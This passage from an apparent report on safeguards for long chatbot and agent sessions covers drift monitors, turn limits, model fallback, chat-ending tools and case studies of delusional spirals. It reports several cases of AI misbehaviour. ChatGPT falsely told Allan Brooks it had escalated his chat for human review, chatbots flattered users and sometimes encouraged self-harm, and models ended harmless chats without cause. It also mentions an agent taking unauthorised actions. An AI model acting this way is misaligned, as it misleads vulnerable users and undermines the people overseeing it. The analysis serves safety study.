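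Because a deployed monitor wouldn't have the right answers to check against, Şenol tested signs it could observe, such as whether repeated answers agreed, whether the reasoning contradicted itself and how similar the wording of repeated replies was. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy dropped from 61 to 8 percent while the similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has settled on a wrong balance can keep reasoning from it consistently. With thresholds set to keep false alarms to about 5 percent, none of the signs gave a reliable warning across the models. Accuracy also began to fall at the first turn, before a detector could collect a sample of normal behaviour for comparison.

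Even a monitor that knew the right answers would learn little from one conversation. Suppose it averages the last *W* answers in each of *m* conversations, and that accuracy falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the answers are independent, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = [*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / √(*mW*),

where *a* depends on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts and *b* on how often it wants to catch a real drop. With normal accuracy of 80 percent, a window of 20 answers, 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection, *a* is 1.64 and *b* is 0.84. The smallest detectable drop is then 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. That is for a single check. A real monitor checks again at every turn, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm, and in Şenol's simulations one conversation had to get worse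 by about 50 points.

A tutoring company could learn from thousands of sessions that its chatbot tends to get worse around turn 30, and might set a turn limit accordingly. It would have much more trouble telling whether a particular session is one of the bad ones. Drift towards flattery may be easier to catch than a wrong stock count, because it shows in the wording.

### Safety summaries

A reset can make danger harder for a monitor to detect, because it clears the warning signs from the context along with the drift. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a former colleague ruined his life and deserves to be punished for it. A turn limit ends the session, and in the next one he asks what time her office closes, a question that looks harmless without the earlier conversation.

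OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*. A model trained for safety tasks writes short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them in later chats only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. An operator could combine these notes with a reset, so that the new session keeps a record of the danger but not the chatbot's old replies.

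OpenAI released the summaries together with new training that helps the model use context, and tested the combination on difficult conversations that simulated high-risk situations. The figures below show how much more often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

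OpenAI gives no baselines and doesn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the model had given the safe response in 40 of 100 tests, a relative gain of 50 percent would raise that to 60, and a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90. "Improved by 50%" usually means a relative gain, but the announcement fits either reading.

The older version can have given the intended response in at most two-thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests, or at most half if the gain is in percentage points, because the newer version's rate can't exceed 100 percent. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these results don't show how often the older version failed in ordinary use.

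The gains in single conversations probably come more from the training than from the summaries, which are mainly meant to carry information between chats. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. OpenAI doesn't report how often a summary wrongly marks someone as a risk, a mistake that could affect every later chat until the summary expires.

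### Showing users how the model is changing

A monitor can also show its readings to the user without ending the conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their software read six traits from the model's activations, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. A circular chart of the traits updated after every message, and a note in the chat named the trait that had moved most.

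In a randomised experiment, 246 people chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes. They saw either no chart, a fixed chart of the chatbot's starting traits, or the changing chart. They then rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers measured accuracy by comparing these ratings with the readings from the activations. Seeing a chart improved accuracy by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the changing chart improved it by 0.32 more than the fixed one. People with charts were also less overconfident about predicting the chatbot's behaviour.

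These effects are modest, and some improvement was likely because the charts showed the same readings that the researchers used to score the answers. In a preliminary test with an ordinary assistant, messages meant to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06, compared with a 0.66 rise in the empathy reading for messages meant to provoke empathy. A chart might therefore barely move while a chatbot is flattering someone.

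Karny and colleagues measured understanding, so we don't know whether anyone would leave a harmful conversation sooner. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, warned users spiraled less often, but those simulated users reasoned perfectly about the warning.

### Switching models instead of stopping

Fallback keeps the conversation open but switches it to another model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive chats, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they reply, and OpenAI said they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. It gave no figures for how often the router misses distress or wrongly detects it.

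Switching to a new model is gentler than a locked screen because the student might notice only a slower reply, but the new model may start to drift too from the context it is given.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the danger lay in what the stronger model could do. The user saw a notice when this happened. Anthropic said the switch occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and admitted that some harmless requests would be flagged too. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 with the fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8, so the switch did remove the stronger model's extra ability in that area.

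Anthropic chose to accept many false trips when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This follows the threshold formula, under which the threshold should be low when a false trip leaves the user with only a somewhat weaker answer and a miss could lead to deaths.

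In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Anthropic says the new version is better at recognizing harmless requests and still generally catches dangerous ones, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses dangerous requests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much risk, if any, the change added.

Even mild false trips cause problems when they happen often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. With Fable 5.1, released in September, some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions over hacking per session. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test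 prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a safeguard switches a conversation to a weaker model, that model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The safeguard may then trip again if the flagged request is still in the history. The classifiers also read saved memory and files, so opening a new session may not help if the trigger is in either of those. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching, then edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves.

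Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's safeguards initially weakened some answers about developing advanced AI models without telling the user, and that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because users can probe it for gaps, and that choosing an invisible one had been "the wrong tradeoff".

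For some requests to GPT-5.6 about hacking or biology, OpenAI can also hold the reply while a second check runs, then release or withhold it. Repeated flags can put every request from an account through this check for a time. Unlike a locked chat, this restriction stays in place when the user opens a new session, somewhat like a latch in an industrial plant.

### Limits and pauses for agents

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. A *step limit* caps how many times the loop runs, and a *budget limit* caps the time, tokens or money the agent can use. Both are useful when an agent is stuck, like the customer-service agent that repeated the same phone checks until it ran out of steps. But a sensible cap can soon become too low. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*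 reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

Stopping an agent can do more damage than stopping a chat, because the agent may leave a task half done. Suppose the tutoring company asks an agent to move 400 student accounts to a new system, and the agent deletes the old accounts before creating the new ones. If it reaches its step limit between those two steps, some students have no account. Programmers can prevent this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all get cancelled. They can also reserve the last few steps for the agent to finish what it is doing and write down what remains.

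Rolling back a transaction can't unsend an email, so a safeguard for irreversible actions has to work before the agent acts. For sensitive security work, OpenAI's developer guide recommends pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and blocking them if no review is available. Such pauses needn't be very frequent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found only a tiny fraction of agents' actions were irreversible. It also reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

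Approving each action separately can still miss a gradual departure from the task. *CUSUM*-style totals, which add up small deviations across steps, are one way to catch this too. In an example from *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), an agent had to turn a computer's volume up to maximum. It finished at step 4 but carried on with plausible-looking confirmation steps. No single step was serious enough to trigger the monitor, but by step 6 the deviations had added up to 0.21, just above the threshold of 0.20. A second score for the whole run had also passed its own threshold, so the alarm didn't depend on that narrow margin alone.

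OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the full course of an agent's work. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after it took actions that its users had not authorised. The new monitor checks for signs that the agent is crossing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore delays the work but needn't throw away hours of it, as a hard stop might.

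OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again with the new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a detection rate or a false-trip rate.

The replay was a reasonable first test, but its results are easy to overrate. The model doesn't act the same way every time, and the reconstructions were imperfect, so a run without trouble might mean only that the model happened to behave. OpenAI had also redesigned its safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. In live use, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. The first version was deliberately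 cautious, and the company has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Letting the user resume makes sense when the user can judge the problem from outside. A programmer, for example, can see from the log that an agent was about to delete the wrong folder. But in a long personal conversation, the chatbot's replies may have shifted the user's judgement. A student who has come to believe that only the chatbot understands her will probably press "continue".

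## Two deployed systems: Bing Chat's turn limit and Claude's ability to end chats

In February 2023, Microsoft capped the length of every Bing Chat session because long sessions were going wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats with abusive users, mainly in case the model has interests that abuse could harm. These are the clearest public examples of a turn limit and a forced ending in ordinary use. However, neither company appears to have published the figures needed to tell whether its safeguard made conversations safer.

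### Bing Chat's limits

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that within days, some replies expressed anger, fear or confusion. After one user said they were a journalist, Bing replied that it felt "betrayed and angry". It also described future events in the past tense, failed basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong.

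On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

Testers soon asked for longer chats. Five days later, in a follow-up titled *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft raised the limits slightly and promised to raise them further. It said it had set the original limit because of "a handful of cases", and that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long and intricate sessions. Ordinary searches had also been counting toward users' daily limit, which Microsoft said it would stop. More increases followed over the spring, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that the limits had reached 30 turns per chat and 300 per day by 1 June.

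| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Each pair of limits allowed ten full sessions a day. Reaching the session limit cleared the context but let the user continue immediately, while reaching the daily limit made them wait until the next day.

Microsoft justified the first limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a spokesperson told Prakash that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. About one in ten therefore had 15 or more, which is longer than five turns whether or not Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages. If people had kept chatting as before, the limit would have interrupted at least a tenth of conversations. If the confusion occurred only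 in the 1 percent with 50 or more messages, at least nine in ten of those interruptions would have been unnecessary.

By September 2023, the limit rarely affected users. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, as writing that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously". He described the limit as mainly a way to slow down bots and to remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. He added that software could detect a change of subject automatically, but the extra call to the model would make Bing slower, which is the usual trade-off in replacing a count with a classifier.

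Parakhin was presumably exaggerating, since 1 percent of conversations had reached 50 messages in February. If he was roughly right, though, the 30-turn limit can't have done much to reduce drift.

### What the Bing episode can prove

The 5-turn limit certainly prevented some bad replies, because it ended sessions before the later turns in which they would have appeared. It is much less clear whether people who started a new session had better conversations than they would have had by continuing the old one. Microsoft gave no error rates for before or after the change. Experiments on clearing a model's context make Microsoft's explanation plausible, but they tested other models under other conditions.

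Even if the strange replies did become rarer after 17 February, the turn limit may not have been the reason, because Microsoft was changing several things at once. It told Prakash that it had already updated the service several times in response to feedback. Five days after introducing the limit, it was preparing to test a setting that let users choose between short, precise answers and longer, chattier ones. Some of the reported mistakes, such as getting the year wrong, also had no obvious connection with conversation length and could happen on the first turn.

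According to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), an automated classifier could also end a Bing chat, and instructions attributed to Bing told the model to stop responding when it was in a confrontation with the user. People complained that these endings came too often, which Ensign and colleagues think was probably because their main purpose was to avoid controversial replies. If Bing seemed calmer in 2023, the cause may therefore have been the classifier, the instructions, the updates or the turn limit.

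When Microsoft raised the limit in stages, it could have run the missing randomised test by raising it for only half of the users at first. It may have done so privately. The public evidence shows that a company can introduce a turn limit overnight and that users will object to a five-turn limit.

### How Claude ends a chat

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced a much narrower safeguard. The models can end a chat in the company's consumer apps if the user explicitly asks them to, or if the user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange.

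Claude ends a chat with a special command, or *tool*. According to Ensign and colleagues, the tool's instructions in July 2025 required Claude to give an explicit warning before using it. If the user had asked to end the chat, they first had to confirm that they understood the ending was permanent.

Claude was also not allowed to use the tool in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. The exclusion in the public announcement is narrower and covers only cases where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The difference could matter to the student, who may well count as being in a mental health crisis when she is miserable about her parents at midnight, even if she is at no imminent risk of harm. She is unlikely to see the tool used under either wording, though, because she is neither abusive nor asking for anything harmful.

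The motive was *model welfare*, the idea that an AI system might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has either, and describes the feature as an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred other tasks to harmful ones and showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so. Anthropic says the feature also has some relevance to safety.

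Ending a chat stops that thread for good, but it is closer to a soft interrupt for the user, who can open a new chat immediately. Other conversations on the account are unaffected. Anthropic also lets users edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, so that they don't lose an important long conversation. The new branch keeps everything before the edited message in the model's context. If someone edits message 60, the first 59 messages are still there, along with any drift they contain.

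It can also be difficult to get Claude to end a chat. A reporter for The Decoder tried, but Claude "just kept chatting" (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

### The 2026 system cards

A *system card* is a long report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards repeatedly discussed the ability to end chats because the models brought it up in interviews about their own situation.

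For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had another model interview Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 topics. On two of these topics, being unable to leave some interactions and dealing with abusive users, Mythos Preview most often suggested making the tool for ending chats available everywhere it is deployed. In three longer, manual interviews, the tool's absence from Claude Code consistently ranked high among the model's concerns. But Mythos Preview also said repeatedly that in most cases it would rather help an abusive user than leave.

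Anthropic then had five models choose between one of these changes to their own circumstances and a small benefit to a user, such as saving someone several hours of work. On average, the models chose the ability to form lasting relationships 88 percent of the time and the ability to end interactions only 23 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any change tested. The choices shifted considerably with the wording of the question, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

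A similar concern appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the summary *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the model's only concern was being able to end conversations wherever it is deployed, and 42 percent of the interviews that touched on this were mildly negative about the current situation. At that point, some models could end chats on Claude's website, but none could in Claude Code or through the developer API.

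By June, Claude Mythos 5 was giving a different reason for wanting to be able to end chats. Anthropic found that in interviews the model described leaving an abusive user as a minimal form of control, not as relief from distress. The commentary *Fable and Mythos model welfare* points out that Mythos 5 can already leave such users. The ability has since reached Claude Code as well, according to the write-up of a small experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

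It is uncertain how much these interviews reveal about a model's interests, and Anthropic repeatedly warns that training may have shaped the answers. The answers also come from the model at its most typical. When Anthropic added the interview questions to the end of three simulated therapy sessions in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character, the answers were noticeably more negative. If drift changes what a model says about its situation, it may also change when the model decides to leave, which would be a problem for any safeguard that relies on the model's own choice. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

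### When models leave if they can

Ensign and colleagues gave many models a way out of a conversation and counted how often they took it. They compared three methods.

| Method | How the model leaves | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a command that ends the chat | The model can forget it in a long context |
| Phrase | It writes an agreed string of text | The model can forget it, and the phrase can leak into ordinary replies |
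| Question | Software inserts a message asking whether it wants to leave | Extra computation, more false exits, and answers that depend on the order of the options |

Claude uses the first method. The tool requires little computation, but its description sits near the start of the context, and the model may lose track of it in long conversations, where a safeguard against drift would need to work best. Asking a fresh question at every turn avoids this problem, but about 22 percent of the exits it produced were false.

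To estimate how often models would leave in practice, the researchers took real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot logs. Three open models replied to every user message, with the earlier conversation in their context. Depending on the model and method, they left between 0.28 and 32 percent of conversations.

Those figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each log came from a different model, and Ensign and colleagues found that this alone could make exits up to four times as common, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. After allowing for this and for the false exits, they estimated the real range at 0.06 to 7 percent. The upper end would be intolerable in a product, because a chatbot with a million conversations a day would end 70,000 of them.

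To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages based on the situations in which models had left. The median exit rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open models. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because 1,460 of the messages concern harmful requests. A few models left almost regardless of the message's content.

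Leaving a conversation and refusing a request were partly separate behaviours. In the real conversations, up to 13 percent ended in an exit without a matching refusal. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but leave more often. With some jailbreaks, up to 34 percent of BailBench replies combined an exit with no refusal, compared with 2 percent or less normally. Letting a model leave could therefore stop some attacks that a refusal misses.

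The 13 and 34 percent figures are approximations. A model that calls the exit tool often writes nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would have refused. For the tool and the phrase, they measured the chance of an exit and the chance of no refusal separately, then multiplied them. If a model refuses a certain message half the time and leaves half the time, this method gives 25 percent, even if every exit would have come with a refusal. The true figure could be lower or higher.

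Many exits were clearly unwarranted. Models left after users correctly pointed out a mistake, and Qwen's stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. Messages in capital letters could also trigger an exit, as could disgusting but normal facts about the body, harmless role play, concerns about mental health, and a discussion of writer's block. If a tutoring chatbot leaves when a student corrects it by typing "NO, x IS NEGATIVE", she loses its help just as the conversation is getting back on track.

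Ensign and colleagues suggest making exits less final. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, can block a user for a period that gets longer with repeated or serious offences. The model could also stay silent without closing the chat, then respond again once the user calms down or changes the subject. Apart from the real logs, their tests had at most two or three user messages, so they don't show how exits change over fifty turns.

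### A small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6

In 2026 an independent author tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses a tool for ending chats under rules like Anthropic's. The model had the tool in 96 of the 208 conversations. Simulated users sent five to eight scripted messages regardless of its replies, stopping early only if the model ended the chat.

| Type of conversation | Chats the model ended |
|---|---|
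| The user asks to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| The user persists with harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| The user keeps the chat going in a pointless loop | 2 of 8 |
| The user is rude but wants help with a task | 2 of 12 |
| The user insults the model | 0 of 16 |
| The user is in a crisis | 0 of 8 |

The model also never ended a chat when users pleaded with it to stay or insisted that it existed to serve them. It mostly followed the rules, but it ended chats with two frustrated users and no abusive ones, even though Anthropic gave abuse as one reason for the feature.

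This is one person's work with few conversations per category. Two exits in twelve chats are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 48 percent. No exits in eight crisis chats is encouraging, but a model that ended a quarter of such chats would still end none in a sample of eight about one time in ten.

The author also examined the replies before any exit, because a model that can end a chat might hold its position more firmly. If anything, the model became slightly more conciliatory towards users who insulted it or persisted with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies itself, without being told which chats had the tool, and a second Claude model checked a sample. The exits are stronger evidence because the software recorded them directly.

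In a couple of the harmful-request chats, the model gave the user what they wanted and didn't end the chat. An exit tool can't help in such a case, because the model would decide whether to leave using the same judgement that failed to make it refuse.

Frustrated users matter more than the table suggests because there are so many of them. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic looked at the 1.7 percent of conversations on Claude's website in which the model's replies had taken on a negative tone. Of these, 97 percent involved a failed task and a critical user, 8.6 percent involved strongly abusive language, and 1.5 percent involved a distressed user who was rejecting help (the groups overlap). If a model ended every such conversation, nearly all the users it cut off would be people whose task it had just failed to do. Only about 1 in 4,000 of all conversations involved these distressed users,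 but ending the conversation may harm them the most.

### The case for hanging up

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats in order to protect the model. In October 2025 the journalist James O'Donnell argued in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots should end chats to protect the user. A chatbot will keep producing fluent, agreeable text for as long as someone keeps typing, and he believes this can feed delusions and make a crisis worse. Companies usually respond to signs of danger by redirecting the conversation or suggesting a helpline, but the user can ignore the suggestion and keep talking. O'Donnell thinks ending the chat would be a powerful safeguard for people who show signs of harmful use, and that companies can no longer justify refusing to consider it.

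The main objection is that cutting someone off can hurt them. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told O'Donnell that stopping the conversation can be dangerous if the person has become dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI told him that experts had said continuing to talk might be better than ending the chat. Anthropic had no plans to use its own chat-ending tool to protect people. O'Donnell accepts that it would be hard to write the rules, such as how long a block should last, but he doesn't think that excuses companies from trying.

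Much of the disagreement depends on what the person does in the hour after the chat ends. If she goes to bed or calls a friend, ending the chat probably helped. If she pastes the conversation into another company's chatbot, ending it achieved very little, and if she sits alone believing that the one thing that understood her has rejected her, it may have done serious harm. In the threshold formula, these outcomes determine whether *e*, the share of harm that a stop prevents, is large, close to zero or negative. O'Donnell and OpenAI are in effect guessing at different values of *e*, and both could be right about different people.

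Pistilli suggested that an ending might be justified when a chatbot encourages someone to shun real relationships, or when delusional themes appear. The first condition would apply to the tutoring chatbot at turn 52, when it tells the student that nobody else understands her. But the chatbot's reply is at fault, so it seems odd to lock the student out. The company could withhold the reply and pass her to a person, or to a different model with a short note about what went wrong. This would stop the harmful conversation without leaving her alone at midnight, which addresses much of Pistilli's worry. It wouldn't satisfy O'Donnell in every case, since someone who has talked to chatbots for hours every day may need to spend less time with any chatbot.

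Another argument for ending abusive chats, separate from crises and model welfare, is that it might be good for users to find that abuse has a consequence, since people who spend a lot of time with chatbots may pick up social habits there. This seems a weak reason on its own, because a user who can immediately open a new chat mostly learns that abuse has no consequence.

### Comparing the two systems

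Microsoft's limit and Anthropic's tool fail in nearly opposite ways.

| | Bing Chat's turn limit | Claude's ability to end chats |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A count of turns | The model's choice, or the user's request |
| Purpose | To stop long sessions from confusing the model | To spare the model abusive conversations, in case it has welfare |
| Likely false trips | Most sessions that reached five turns | Rare in normal use, according to Anthropic |
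| Likely missed trips | Anything that goes wrong before the limit | Slow drift, and harm to users who are polite |
| How the user continues | Clears the context with one click, up to a daily limit | Opens a new chat, or edits an old message |
| What the model still reads | Nothing from the old session | Everything before the edited message, if the user edits one |

Bing's turn limit was meant to clear a confused context, which required the user to start again, so the broom icon that opened a new chat was part of the remedy. For Claude, an easy restart undermines the purpose of ending a chat, because an abusive user can continue almost immediately. But it also limits the harm from mistakes. If the model wrongly ends a chat with a frustrated programmer, the programmer loses a few seconds and may become more frustrated. Anthropic would need far more confidence in the model's judgement if ending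 a chat also locked the account for a week, which is roughly the block O'Donnell's proposal would need to be effective.

Neither system would have helped the student much during her evening of 60 turns. Bing's first limit would have interrupted her every five turns, nine times, and then shut her out for the day after turn 50. She would not have reached the harmful reply at turn 52, but only by coincidence, and the same limit would have cut off a student who was still happily factorising. Under the June limits, her first session would have ended at turn 30, soon after she mentioned her parents, and she could have continued in a second session. Claude would not have used its tool to end her conversation unless she asked it to. If her distress had become obvious, its instructions would have required it to stay.

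## Case reports of harm in very long conversations

The student and her tutoring chatbot are invented, and most of the experiments on drift used simulated users. The evidence about real people who came to harm in long conversations consists mainly of chat logs, which they or their families handed over, and court papers. These records can show what a chatbot wrote, message by message, but not how often such harm happens. In the court cases, the two sides disagree about what caused the harm.

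### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues appear to have used the same group to estimate how users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusions. Some participants came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel or had supernatural powers, and many thought the chatbot was conscious. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

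The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are labels such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, half of them picked at random. In the random half, Gemini found 49 matches, while the researchers found 25 by majority vote. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two on average, though the error varies by code.

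The same check shows how well the method would work as a runtime monitor. People confirmed only 19 of Gemini's 49 matches, even though every log came from someone who had reported harm. In ordinary chats, an even smaller share of matches would probably be correct. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

### Many short chats and a few enormous ones

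The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, and the mean was about 82 messages, or 41 turns. The shorter half of the conversations therefore contains at most 9 percent of all messages. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, and three of the 19 people account for 57 percent of the total.

At least half of these conversations would never have reached a 30-turn limit like Bing's, and the longest would have reached it 84 times. The limit would act where most of the text is, but it counts turns in a session and ignores how many sessions a person has. One participant exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of about 100 turns a day. Half of that person's conversations had 31 messages or fewer, too few to reach the limit. On an average day, this person would have exceeded Bing's original daily limit of 50 turns.

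Some participants also worked hard to undo resets. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into several new conversations and kept improving it, deliberately pushing *c* in the carry-over table towards 1. Others used coded greetings to check that a new session was still "their" chatbot. Many feared that the company would erase it, and Moore and colleagues think such fears fuelled delusions about AI developers. A user in that state could take a forced ending as proof that these fears were justified.

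### Flattery, romance and replies to people in crisis

In one passage, Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages, and in another, more than 70 percent. Both figures are less damning than they sound because the researchers counted restating what the user had just written as sycophancy, and good listeners do that too. I find it more worrying that 37.5 percent of the messages attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas. In one, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". This resembles the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, though the real users were probably much less careful reasoners than the simulated ones.

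Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either side, as after other messages. They lasted more than 50 percent longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. The analysis adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came. Such messages may keep people talking, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will also both write romantic messages and stay longer, and the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. An operator can still use the messages to predict which conversations will run long, but blocking romantic replies might not shorten them.

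The researchers read every message that Gemini had matched as suicidal and confirmed 69, less than 0.02 percent of all messages. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT as a whole is 0.05 percent, although its definition is probably broader. A monitor that searched only for suicidal language would have flagged very little in most of these logs.

After those 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4 percent of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9 percent of the time. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7 percent of the time. The study is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violence, giving a third in one place and 17 percent, or about 14 messages, in another.

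### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him for about three weeks. The conversation ran to a million words over 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025), *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, in Fortune's Chinese edition.

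Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore have detected the problem from the text, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI was running those tools on his chats in May, or that anyone at the company saw a warning.

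Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it claimed to have manually triggered a review. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was "marked for human review". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

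These claims directed Brooks to a channel that didn't exist. They came after the delusion had broken, so they didn't prolong it. A false assurance like this could do more damage in the middle of a crisis, because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions that another distressed user, who died in April 2025, thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

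Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he objected, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no better response.

Several safeguards could have taken effect well before this. Three hundred hours in three weeks is about 14 hours a day, so a timer would have flagged his use within a day or two, without any need to assess his mathematics. If his messages and the replies were as long as the student's, a million words would make about 3,300 turns, and a 30-turn limit would have stopped him about five times a day. A monitor that checked the chatbot's replies might have acted earliest, by withholding a reply that praised the formula or by sending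 the conversation to another model.

Whether any of this would have helped depends on what Brooks would have done next. Nolan reports that another chatbot, Google Gemini, helped him break free, which is some evidence that a fresh context helps. But Gemini was also a different model, and Brooks may already have had doubts when he consulted it. If a turn limit had stopped him in the first week, he could have opened a new session and presented the formula as an established discovery, and ChatGPT might then have continued as before.

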